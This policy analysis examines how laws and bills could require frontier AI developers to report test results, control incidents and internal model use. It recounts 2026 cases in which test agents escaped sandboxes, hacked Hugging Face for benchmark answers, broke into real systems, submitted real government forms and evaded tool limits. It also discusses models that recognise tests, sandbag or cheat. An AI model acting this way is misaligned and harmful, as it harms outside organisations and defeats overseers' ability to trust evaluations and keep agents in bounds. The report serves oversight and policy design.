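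Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. An average of 5 percent across 20 tasks could mean that the model always solves one task and never solves the other 19, in which case repetition wouldn't help an attacker. Developers should therefore report results for each task. Repetition is also more useful to an attacker who can recognize success. A hacker knows at once whether an attack worked, but someone following instructions for a pathogen may need weeks in a laboratory to find out.

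### What the rules and bills require

The main instruments differ most in whether they oblige a company to run any tests.

| Instrument | Results covered | When and to whom | Duty to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Commerce proposal | Relevant red-team tests | In confidence, within 30 days of the bureau's questions | None |
| California SB 53 | Risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | Public, at release | Only what the company's own framework promises |
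| FRONTIER Act | Each assessment of catastrophic risk under the company's framework | Public, at release | Through the framework, for which Commerce would set minimum requirements |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Risk analysis, model behavior and outside evaluations | To the AI Office before release, with later updates | Yes |

The Commerce proposal was the most flexible because the bureau could ask about topics beyond those listed, as LawAI, a legal research institute, points out. But the bureau could have received results only from tests that someone had run.

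State laws rely on publication. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes reports that summarize a model's capabilities, intended uses, risk-assessment results, third-party evaluations and safeguards. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois closely follows the California and New York model but adds outside audits. These audits start in 2028 and check whether the company complies with the law and has adequate internal controls, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains. An auditor could confirm that a company followed every procedure without learning whether the company's tests were any good.

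Under the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives, developers could not knowingly give a false impression in a release report. This would probably bar a company from reporting 20 attempts in which the model failed while omitting 200 in which it succeeded. But developers would have to report only the assessments they conducted under "the frontier AI framework at issue," and only large developers would need a framework. A smaller developer with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations might truthfully list no assessments. A drafter could fix this by requiring every covered developer to report its risk tests, whether or not it has a framework.

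The EU requires the most of developers. The AI Act itself requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, as CSET notes in its analysis of the Code of Practice. Companies that sign the code must also submit a Safety and Security Model Report before release and update it as risks change, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

### The incentive not to test

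A duty to report test results can discourage a company from testing. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyzes a company that can pay to find out how dangerous its product is. If disclosure is voluntary, the company can publish good results and withhold bad ones. Customers become somewhat suspicious when it publishes nothing, but it may simply not have run the test. Testing is worth less to the company if disclosure is mandatory, because it can no longer hide a bad result.

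Suppose a test costs $2 million. It has an 80 percent chance of a reassuring result, which would bring in $5 million of extra business, and a 20 percent chance of an alarming result, which would cost the company $20 million if officials or customers learned of it. The company expects to gain $2 million by testing if it can keep an alarming result secret (0.8 × 5 − 2), but to lose $2 million if it must report the result (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 − 2), so a reporting requirement would discourage it from testing.

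Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. In their analysis, voluntary disclosure can be better because companies test more, so customers learn of more favorable results about safe products. This benefit matters less for national security, where officials mainly need the unfavorable results that a voluntary system lets companies withhold.

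Developers also have their own reasons to test, such as fixing faults and reassuring business customers, so a reporting duty probably won't make them stop testing altogether. It is more likely to reduce optional work, such as spending another week trying to draw out an ability after a test finds no sign of it. An outsider would find the reduction hard to detect.

#### Minimum tests

The usual reply is that the law should require a minimum set of tests. Polinsky and Shavell accept that if a government could perfectly regulate testing, it should also require companies to disclose the results. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supports the Commerce proposal but warns that companies might still release models without enough safety testing. In NTIA's *Required Evaluations*, a U.S. government report, one commenter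 observes that companies have little incentive to hire outside auditors unless a law or a customer requires it. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* compares AI with medicine, where drug companies must run clinical trials within a framework set by the Food and Drug Administration.

The difficulty is that regulators have to know what to test. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of U.S. bicycle makers, which must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but don't have to test them with a heavier one. Mattress makers must test for fire resistance over 30 minutes, but don't have to test for longer or measure how toxic the smoke is. An AI test can become outdated much faster than a brake test, and a developer that knows the exact questions can train its model to do badly on them.

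The law could instead set the standard of testing and let the agency update the tests. The EU Code does something like this. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the Code's rules on drawing out a model's abilities require at least state-of-the-art methods that match what likely misusers could do. A company worried about criminal gangs could not meet this standard by typing a few questions into a chat window. Its testers might have to fine-tune the model or give it better tools and more computing power.

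For automated tests, a U.S. rule could require at least 59 attempts on each important task. If all 59 failed, the developer could rule out a success rate above 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. That many attempts would be unreasonable in trials with human volunteers, which are slow and expensive. For every danger on the agency's list, which could start with those in the capability rule, the developer should have to report a result or write "not tested" and give a reason. A company could still leave some dangers untested, but it would have to tell officials who could order a test.

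### Release dates or fixed intervals

Most of these rules require companies to report results when they release a model. This is convenient, since companies already test models and publish reports then. The timing also gives a safety team some leverage, because the product can't go out until the report is finished. Customers get the information when they start using the model.

But a release is also a bad time to ask for careful work. Companies hurry to launch ahead of competitors, and managers will press staff to finish any remaining tasks quickly. If the developer finds a puzzling result two days before launch, the safety team may have to choose between delaying a major product to investigate and writing a reassuring sentence about the result. Adding more requirements at this point may just produce more rushed tests.

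Reporting at release is often too late as well, because staff may have used the model for months by then and a thief could already have copied it. Heavy requirements at release might even encourage a company to avoid them by keeping its best model internal. A quarterly report would avoid these problems by covering the most capable models on a set date, whether or not they have been released. The Center for AI Policy supported the quarterly schedule in the Commerce proposal.

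Fixed reporting intervals can leave officials with outdated results. If a company reports on March 31 and finishes a much better model on April 1, officials may have to rely on tests of the older model for three months. This delay is reasonable if progress is slow and the safeguards have some margin, but if an ability doubles every three months, the new model could be twice as capable as the last one reported. A company could also time its work so that a new model was still officially unfinished on the reporting date.

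A drafter can use both dates. Full results would be due quarterly, and at release the company would only have to identify the last tested version, state what had changed since, and retest where the changes could matter. A company that adds a new language to a chatbot probably doesn't need to repeat its bioweapons tests, but one that lets the chatbot run code for hours without supervision should repeat its cyber tests. The EU system already allows for some of this, because the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes evaluations as "integral along the entire model lifecycle." A template that METR (2025) based on the Code has sections for updating model reports and for estimating when models will reach higher risk tiers.

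The FRONTIER Act would also require the licensed outside bodies that assess very large developers to report at least every six months, or more often if they judged that the risks required it. Six months is a long time in this field, so these assessments could supplement quarterly results but not replace them.

### Models that recognize or cheat on tests

Anyone who relies on a score assumes that the model behaves in a test roughly as it would elsewhere. Researchers have found growing reasons to doubt this. *The Evaluation Differential*, a May 2026 paper, describes how, during a web-research test, Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that it was being evaluated and named the test. The paper also cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9 percent of transcripts from one alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

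Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios when Anthropic altered its internal activity to suppress its stated awareness of tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites Schoen and colleagues, who found that adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found at most small effects on the answers of reasoning models with public weights.

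The rate at which models mention a test is only a lower bound on how often they recognize one. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 transcripts and finds misbehavior in ten, a rate of 1 percent. In 90 of the other transcripts, the model mentioned being tested. Leaving those 90 out raises the rate only to 1.1 percent. But if the model silently recognized the test in another 810 transcripts and behaved well for that reason, its rate of misbehavior when it did not suspect a test would be ten in 100, or 10 percent.

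Safety training can make evaluation results less reliable. OpenAI found that training models against scheming (covertly pursuing the wrong goals) reduced covert behavior but also made the models more aware of their situation. *The Evaluation Differential* points out that some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models recognizing the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

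A model can also cheat, by finding the answers online or exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, and get a high score without the skill the test was meant to measure. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face for test answers in July 2026 are an extreme example. Their test score would have been invalid, but the break-in was strong evidence of hacking ability. Developers should report cheating separately instead of just deleting the run.

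Reported scores are still useful, but officials should not give every result the same weight. If a model produces a working attack during a test, it is capable of producing one, whether or not it detected the test. A failure is weaker evidence of what the model can do, because it may have deliberately underperformed. Good behavior in an alignment test is even weaker evidence if the model probably detected that it was being tested.

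Developers can supply some of the missing evidence by reporting how often the model mentioned being tested, how they searched for such mentions, and whether the results changed when they made the test more realistic or suppressed the model's awareness of it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a public tool that measures how easily models can detect a particular test. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes an audit that ends with a restricted claim instead of a score. For example, a developer might claim that its model behaved well in short conversations where it showed no sign of suspecting a test, and make no claim about long tasks. Officials may find this less convenient than a single number, but it reflects what the developer knows more accurately.

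### Access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can find dangers that a company's own staff have missed, but they need enough access and time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels of access to a model:

- With black-box access, evaluators can send questions and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning.
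- With grey-box access, they can also see some of what happens inside, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word.
- With white-box access, they can examine all of its internal activity and fine-tune it.

Evaluators with deeper access to a model are less likely to miss a dangerous ability. An evaluator who has only the public version may mistake a refusal for inability, and limits on the number of requests may keep them from making enough attempts to get a reliable result. Even without access to the model's internals, evaluators can learn a lot more if the company gives them a version that doesn't refuse.

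Evaluators often have little time, too. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, as Charnock and colleagues note. The EU Code recommends at least 20 business days, according to Kodama and Chen. It also expects companies to use independent evaluators for each new frontier model, unless the model is considered "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

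The main objection to giving evaluators deep access is security. An evaluator could misuse a model that has no safeguards, and detailed output probabilities can reveal the model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks as other industries do, with temporary accounts, access logs, staff screening and on-site work. They would reserve the deepest access for models that are much more capable than earlier ones, or for cases where the release decision depends on the results. This seems sensible, since a minor update doesn't justify giving another 20 people access to a company's most sensitive system.

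A reporting rule can require the developer to state what access evaluators received, for how long, and what they asked for but did not get, without settling how much access is enough. The FRONTIER Act would require its licensed assessors to describe any material limits on their access. Readers could then distinguish three days of testing on the public chatbot from a month of testing on the model without safeguards, even if both were described as "tested by independent experts."

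Evaluators and developers may disagree about how serious a result is, and *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* found no clear way to resolve such disputes. The evaluator should be able to send its own conclusions to the agency. For public versions, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an arrangement that gives the developer limited time to correct factual errors and request redactions, while the evaluator keeps editorial control.

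### A summary that non-experts can use

A complete evaluation report may be hundreds of pages long, and many officials who have to act on it are not AI specialists. Palisade Research proposed that developers also fill in a short, plain-language summary form covering the findings most relevant to defense. The entries below show what such a form might contain for an imaginary model.

| Question | Answer |
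|---|---|
| What is the most serious thing the model can do? | Take over a common type of office server without human help |
| How often does it succeed? | In 6 of 100 attempts without safeguards; the true rate is probably between 2 and 13 percent |
| How did it do last quarter? | 1 success in 100 attempts, with the same tools |
| How do people compare? | Professional testers with a day each succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts |
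| Who can use this ability now? | About 300 employees; the public version refused in all 100 attempts |
| Did the model seem to know it was a test? | It mentioned this in 9 attempts, all of them failures |
| What did the company not test? | Attacks on industrial equipment; it expects results in March |

An official could read this in two minutes and see that the model is improving quickly, that professionals are still better, and that nobody has tested for an important danger. The official might then ask for the industrial tests sooner.

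A short form also makes it easier to obscure a weakness with reassuring wording. The people who ran the tests should therefore write the answers, and each answer should cite the relevant part of the full results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that standard ratings could help readers compare developers, but only where the scope and methods of the assessments are similar enough. Until developers run comparable tests, a single grade such as "low risk" should not replace the form, because a company could earn a better grade than its rival by testing less thoroughly.

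## Reporting models that act outside their operators' control

In the summer of 2026, several developers learned that models under test had left the test environment and broken into the systems of real organizations. The developers did not intend this, and no thief or spy caused it. A reporting rule that covers only stolen weights and test scores that show dangerous capabilities would miss these events.

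### Why officials need to know whose agent it was

When an AI agent breaks into a company, investigators may be able to see what it did but not who was running it. A fast and skilled intrusion can look like the work of a foreign intelligence service, and officials who reach that conclusion might sanction or retaliate against the wrong country. The developer could correct the mistake with a phone call.

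When Hugging Face disclosed its breach on July 16, 2026, it described the attacker as an autonomous AI agent. The public learned only five days later that OpenAI had been running the agents responsible. Arnold and Llerena do not describe anyone blaming a foreign government in the meantime, but five days would have been a long time not to know who was responsible if the agents had broken into a power company or a military supplier.

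CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that many researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred that summer. Reports of these escapes would help investigators find spies by letting them rule out intrusions that came from developers' tests. Suppose investigators face 50 intrusions by unidentified AI agents, of which 30 are hostile and 20 are escapes from American developers' tests. If developers report 18 of the escapes, investigators can match them by date and target, leaving 32 cases, 94 percent of them hostile. If developers report only five, 45 cases remain, and 67 percent are hostile.

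A domestic rule can't solve the whole problem. If a Chinese company's model escaped from a test and entered an American network, the intrusion would look like a Chinese attack, and no American law would produce a report of the escape. Getting that report would take an arrangement between governments.

An agent that leaves its test environment to get a better score may also exceed its limits when it maintains a power company's software or sorts intelligence reports. An agency would want to know about such an incident before giving the model that kind of work.

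### The federal definition of a control incident

On October 16, 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published voluntary guidance on models that act outside their operators' control. The guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, lists ten practices, from building technical controls to notifying the government. It is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

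Under the guidance, a control incident occurs when an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that break limits its operator set, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task or keep humans in charge. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.

A footnote compares this with the existing federal definition of a cybersecurity incident. In a control incident the AI system is the source of the problem, while in a cybersecurity incident a computer system or its information is the target, so one event can be both.

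| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A hacker copies a model's weights | No | Yes |
| An attacker hides instructions in a web page, and an agent follows them and leaks files | No, because an attacker directed it | Yes |
| An agent leaves a test and enters another company's servers | Yes | Yes |
| An agent makes a large payment that nobody approved | Yes | Not necessarily |

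The distinction between hacks and control incidents is useful because they need different remedies. After a hack, the company has to keep the intruder out, while a control incident requires it to work out why its own agent went beyond its task and whether other copies will do the same. Hoefer (2026) notes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a jailbreak and an agent crossing a boundary by itself can produce similar headlines, although they are very different events.

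The distinction between the two kinds of incident is less clear in the text than in its summary. The federal definition of a cybersecurity incident also includes violations of "acceptable use policies," so an agent that merely files a false form on a public website might cause both kinds.

A drafter could borrow most of the definition for a reporting law, but its exclusion of actions directed by an attacker could delay reports. When an agent starts copying files to an unknown server, its developer may need weeks to find out whether someone planted an instruction. If the duty to report depended on the answer, the developer could wait until it had one. A law should require the report either way and let the agency classify the incident later.

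The word "significant" also needs a clearer definition. The guidance relates severity to the actions taken and their effect on internal or external systems, but leaves a scoring system for later. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces a report on a May meeting, lists an update of the agency's broader incident response guidelines among the next steps. A statute that copied the October wording should therefore let the agency refine it.

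### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents being tested ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful one that the company had not released. Researchers turned off the filters that normally block high-risk cyber requests and confined the agents to a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with no internet access.

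The agents got out of the sandbox and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the benchmark's answers, apparently without explicit instruction from a person. Hugging Face detected the breach and disclosed it on July 16. On July 21, OpenAI said publicly that its agents were responsible.

That account left out most of what an official would need to judge the danger. When Arnold and Llerena wrote about the case later in July, the public did not know how secure the sandbox had been. If it was badly built, the breach was mainly one company's engineering failure, but if it was well built, other developers' sandboxes were probably inadequate too. The public also did not know what instructions the agents had received. A breach by an agent ordered to get the highest possible score at any cost is less surprising than a breach by one given an ordinary request.

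It was also unclear how OpenAI had found out, how long that took, how soon it warned Hugging Face and whether it had seen similar behavior before. The company had given its summary voluntarily, and no law clearly obliged it to answer further questions.

### How each law would treat the breach

#### The state laws

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident. Three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so none of the three applies.

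The remaining category covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The case doesn't have to involve harm, but it must meet every part of the clause.

It is unclear whether the agents were being deceptive. They got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which resembles cheating, but they may simply have used every available means to solve the task. The information public in July did not show whether they had tried to hide anything.

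The behavior must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and it probably did. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill on set tasks in a controlled environment, and nothing suggests that it was testing whether the agents would deceive the company or attack an outsider.

The hardest requirement is that the behavior must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk." Arnold and Llerena doubt that it did, since the breach fell far short of mass injury or enormous damage. One could reply that an agent able to leave its confinement and break into a company by itself has shown two of the abilities that such a catastrophe would require. OpenAI might then argue that the breach only revealed an existing risk without increasing it, and the wording could support either position.

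Even if each condition for reporting is fairly plausible, it may be unlikely that all of them are met. Suppose a company lawyer puts the chance of deception at 60 percent, of falling outside the test's design at 80 percent, and of increased catastrophic risk at 30 percent. If these are independent, the chance that the company must report is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 14 percent. A cautious company would report anyway, but one that wanted to keep quiet could rely on a respectable legal opinion. If it did have to report, the state laws would require little more than the date and a short summary.

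#### The FRONTIER Act

The bill introduced in the House of Representatives repeats the deception clause almost word for word. It also lists "loss of control" of a frontier model, whether or not it causes harm, but doesn't define the phrase.

On a broad reading, OpenAI lost control when its agents left the sandbox and began acting against another company. On a narrower reading, a developer has lost control only if it can't stop the model. OpenAI may have been able to shut down the agents at any moment but not known that it needed to.

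The bill's wording somewhat supports the broad reading. A neighboring clause applies only if there is harm, and the deception clause applies only if catastrophic risk increases, so the lack of any such condition here looks deliberate. But the bill as a whole concerns catastrophic risk, and a court might expect "loss of control" to mean something more serious than a few hours of unauthorized hacking.

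The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a situation in which people fail to keep an autonomous, general-purpose AI within bounds, with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences." The breach may not meet this definition. Oversight plainly failed to constrain OpenAI's agents and the consequences were unintended, but whether they were potentially catastrophic is debatable. The breach is clearly a control incident under the October guidance. The simplest fix would be to replace "loss of control" in the bill with a version of the guidance's definition.

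On balance, OpenAI would probably have had to report the event under the FRONTIER Act. The Act's sponsors would presumably want to hear about such events, so they should not leave it to a court to decide whether developers must report them.

#### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Moran's bill, also in the House of Representatives, covers behavior showing that a model is attempting to evade oversight, deceive its operators, circumvent safeguards, resist shutdown or "obtain unauthorized access to tools, systems, or privileges." An attempt is enough. OpenAI's agents circumvented a safeguard and obtained unauthorized access to Hugging Face's systems, so they fit the description without any inquiry into deception or catastrophe. (The Commerce Department would also need to have designated the models.)

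The difficulty is an exclusion for behavior that tests elicit. It applies only if all of the following are true:

- The behavior arose solely through an evaluation.
- The evaluation was designed to elicit "such behavior."
- The model was not in production deployment.
- The behavior is not indicative of similar behavior in deployment.

The breach arose during an evaluation, though whether it did so "solely" would be easier to judge if the prompts were public. It is more debatable whether OpenAI designed the test to elicit "such behavior." It did if the phrase means hacking in general, but not if it means hacking a real company to get the test's answers. The narrower reading makes more sense, because under the broader one any developer could avoid reporting an escape by pointing out that the test was about escaping or hacking.

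The deployment condition is also ambiguous, because the bill doesn't make clear whether it applies to a model or to particular copies of it. If customers were already using GPT-5.6 Sol, the model was in production, but the copies in the sandbox were not.

Nobody could have known in July whether an agent under similar pressure to finish a task would behave differently in ordinary use. OpenAI could argue that the breach doesn't indicate how the public versions would behave, because they have filters and customers don't ask them to attack things. But that would be a guess, and a company shouldn't be able to avoid its duty to report by guessing.

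The exclusion applies only if every condition is met, so OpenAI would most likely have had to report. Moran's bill is the clearest of the three on this case, mainly because it relies on things a developer can see in its logs.

### The other cases of 2026

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company described them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had acted recklessly and had discounted evidence that the systems were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

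Given that finding, the state laws probably didn't require anyone to report four break-ins by some of the world's most capable models, because the category of incident that doesn't require harm requires deception.

They also expose a weakness in the federal definition. If an operator tells an agent to attack a machine that the operator wrongly believes is simulated, the attack is arguably "instructed" and therefore outside the definition. However, the guidance lists exploiting a weakness caused by human error as a possible control incident, which suggests that the attack could count. A statute should refer to actions the operator did not *intend*, which would cover an agent that attacks the wrong machine because someone misconfigured the test.

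CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported the following month that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. CyberScoop describes all of these cases as escapes from testing environments. At least four major developers had the same kind of failure within a few months, which suggests that it was not specific to one company's models or engineers.

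Anthropic's October disclosures involved less skill. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behavior. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used another web service to avoid limits on its page-fetching tool. Some cases involved federal, state and local government sites. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. The company considered this behavior significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins and found that it had minimal impact.

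The 20 visa applications belong to this group. The model's task was to fill in a practice copy of a U.S. government form. As Hoefer recounts, the practice version failed to load, and the model found the real form on a live State Department site and submitted it there. The department processed none of the applications, which were incomplete, and said nobody had compromised its systems.

Hoefer thinks this looks a lot like a control incident, and he is probably right, because the operator had at least implicitly limited the task to a practice environment and the model went beyond it. It is unclear whether the action was "significant." Twenty unusable forms are a nuisance, but a model that sends invented information to a government without anyone's knowledge could do much more harm with a customs declaration or an emergency call. In another case, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia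 police.

The state deception clause would not help with either, because it covers only deception of the developer, not of government offices.

| Case | State laws | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Probably not | Probably, but "loss of control" has no definition | Probably, though OpenAI could invoke the test exclusion |
| Claude break-ins during cyber tests | Almost certainly not | Uncertain, for the same reason | Probably, with the same argument about the exclusion |
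| Visa applications | No | Doubtful | Uncertain, because the form was open to the public |
| Avoiding limits on a page-fetching tool | No | No | Possibly, as circumventing a safeguard |

The state laws would cover none of the cases in the table, while Moran's bill might cover even the trivial one. A developer with thousands of agents could see workarounds like that one every day.

### Behavior seen only in tests

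Most strange behavior occurs in tests, since that is where developers look for it. It usually affects nobody, which is a good reason to treat it differently from a break-in. Testers put models in tempting situations. For example, they may tell an agent that it is about to be replaced and leave it a way to prevent this. If every bad result had to be reported to the government as an incident, testers would have a motive to use gentler scenarios.

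Still, there is a good argument for reporting some of it. Arnold and Llerena recall that a few months before the Hugging Face breach, the evaluator METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. One model that was supposed to update a web app instead produced a screenshot of a fake version. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face for much the same purpose, to get a good result without doing the work. The earlier cheating was a warning, although observers could easily dismiss it as a quirk of artificial tests, and nobody could have predicted from it when or where an agent would break into a real company.

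The rule could end the exclusion whenever an agent's behavior reaches a real system outside the test environment, whatever the purpose of the test. This is easier to apply than the conditions in Moran's bill, because a developer can check where its agents' network traffic went but can't easily prove that a behavior would not recur in deployment.

Developers should usually report behavior that stays inside a test environment as part of their evaluation results. When they test whether a model will lie, for example, the useful information is how often it lied and under what conditions. Reporting each lie separately would add nothing.

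A model's attempt to copy its own weights elsewhere deserves its own report if it occurs during a test that was not designed to produce it. So does interference with supervision, such as switching off a monitor or altering a log. Either behavior in an ordinary programming test is important evidence about the model, and the developer may also have to question its other records, since they depend on the same monitors.

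### Avoiding both a flood and silence

Suppose a developer runs 200,000 agent tasks a month and finds that the agent exceeds its limits in 1 percent of them, usually in a small way. A duty to report every case would produce 2,000 reports a month. At an hour each, reading them would occupy about a dozen officials full time, and a report on a real break-in might sit unread among reports of minor workarounds. If the agent reached an outside system in one in 500 of these cases, a duty to report only that kind of case would produce four reports a month.

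The other 1,996 still contain information, so the developer should send a quarterly count of them, sorted by type. The count should include the number of tasks, because 30 attempts to avoid a restriction is a much higher rate in 1,000 tasks than in a million. Officials could then see whether a behavior was becoming more common and whether it was appearing at several companies. Hoefer points out that a collection of strange events can reveal a pattern even when each one alone is easy to dismiss as an edge case.

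Related actions should go into one report. An agent that submits 20 forms because of one faulty test has caused one incident, and 20 separate notices would hide that. The developer can update the report if it finds more. As officials come to understand a type of behavior and companies bring it under control, the agency could move it from individual reports to the quarterly count, but should move it back if the behavior becomes more frequent or more harmful.

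But waiting for repetition would be a mistake. Anyone who had noticed the first visa application in May and repaired the test could have prevented the 19 that followed in August. With a threshold of, say, five similar events, the developer would not have had to report at the only time a report could have helped.

These considerations lead to a trigger along the following lines:

A developer must report when one of its AI agents does any of the following without the operator intending it: enters or alters an outside system without permission, submits false information to a public authority, tries to copy model weights, or interferes with the people or programs supervising the agent. The duty applies whether or not anyone is harmed. It does not apply to behavior that a test was designed to produce and that had no effect outside the test.

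This wording covers the Hugging Face breach, the Claude break-ins and the visa applications. It excludes cases where an agent orders the wrong shoes for a customer or finds a way around a limit on its page-fetching tool. Developers also wouldn't have to decide whether the agent meant to deceive anyone. The wording would miss some harmful actions, such as a large payment that nobody approved, and the agency might add them to the list.

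However a reporting rule is worded, developers can report only the actions they notice. According to CyberScoop, METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models in tests because there is too much data for people to read. The October guidance warns against relying on AI monitors alone. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend limiting agents to a list of approved network addresses where possible, and sending any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. If the approved list for the visa test had contained only the practice form, the gateway would have blocked the live site and recorded the attempt in May. A reporting law could reasonably require such a control for agents that a developer tests with their usual safeguards off.

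An organization whose systems a model enters may notice it before the developer does, as Hugging Face did. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public submit a confidential incident report, but would require the Under Secretary of Commerce to review only reports from developers. Reports from companies that find an unknown AI agent in their systems should get the same guaranteed review, because the developer may not yet know that it has lost control of the agent.

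## Reporting internal use and the automation of AI research

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran partly on a model that OpenAI had not released. Officials who followed only public releases would not have known the model existed. Developers usually deploy their strongest models internally first, so a government that watches only released models plans with outdated information.

### The gap between internal and public models

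According to Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, and the company announced the model on April 7. In the 42 days between, anyone judging AI's hacking ability from public models would have badly underestimated it.

Quarterly reports alone would close this gap only if a due date happened to fall within it. If a report is due every 90 days and a model can enter internal use at any point in the cycle, the chance that a due date falls within the 42 days is 42 ÷ 90, or about 47 percent. A company that had reported on February 20 would next have reported on May 21, more than six weeks after the announcement. If the company had been required to notify officials within 14 days of first internal use, they would have known by March 10, four weeks before the announcement.

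The time between a model's first internal use and its release varies a lot. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it, while outside testers had GPT-5 for only three weeks, though OpenAI's own staff may have had it for longer. Competition pushes companies to release models quickly. But a company may hold back a model that speeds up AI research, because selling it would speed up its rivals' research too. It may also decide that a model is too dangerous to sell. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI already fear that some unreleased models are too dangerous, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills 2026).

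Faster research could widen the gap between internal and public models even if the wait before release stays the same. Suppose a model's ability at some task doubles every four months. After six weeks of internal use, a new model is about 1.3 times as capable as the public one it will replace. If AI assistance cuts the doubling time to two months, that figure rises to 1.6. For a six-month wait, it rises from 2.8 to 8. These rates are hypothetical, and nobody knows whether AI will speed up research that much, which is a reason to ask companies what they are seeing.

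### Which models a report should cover

Delaney and colleagues define internal use as any work with unreleased models, or with internal versions of public models that have greater abilities, wider access or fewer safety filters. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) focus instead on what the model is used for. Their paper, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, covers any model that does "privileged" work, such as AI research, producing training data, testing other models or maintaining the company's core systems, even if customers can use the same model.

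A drafter should combine the two definitions. The model's job matters because an ordinary public model that can change its successor's training software could do more damage than a stronger one that only answers staff questions. But a company should also report an unreleased model with advanced hacking skills, even if it has not yet given the model any privileged work.

### Four groups of information

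Charnock and colleagues sort what developers could disclose into four groups.

| Group | Examples | Benefit of disclosure | Risk of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How far internal models exceed public ones; scores on research tasks; their share of internal computing | Outsiders can see sudden jumps and judge how dangerous the models might be | Rivals could learn about a new model or research strategy, and might speed up their own work |
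| Usage | Tasks; how long models work without human steering; how much of their work experts review | Officials can judge how far an error or act of sabotage could spread | Rivals could copy new uses; a high degree of autonomy could attract criticism |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring; limits on what models can do; attempts to fool the monitors | Experts can find weaknesses that the company missed | A thief, or a misbehaving model, could learn how to avoid the safeguards |
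| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; planned responses to bad behavior | Officials can see who controls the models and whether the rules keep up with them | Weak rules could embarrass the company, which might then avoid looking at them closely |

For most of these risks, they recommend publishing a summary and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. This reduces the risks from rivals and thieves fairly well. They admit that it doesn't help a company that fears what the regulator will think. But officials have a particularly good reason to want reports from such a company.

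If a company can't answer every question, Charnock and colleagues would prioritize four: which worrying behaviors it watches for and how it would respond to them, how its internal models differ in ability from its public ones, what safeguards it uses, and what proportion of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews.

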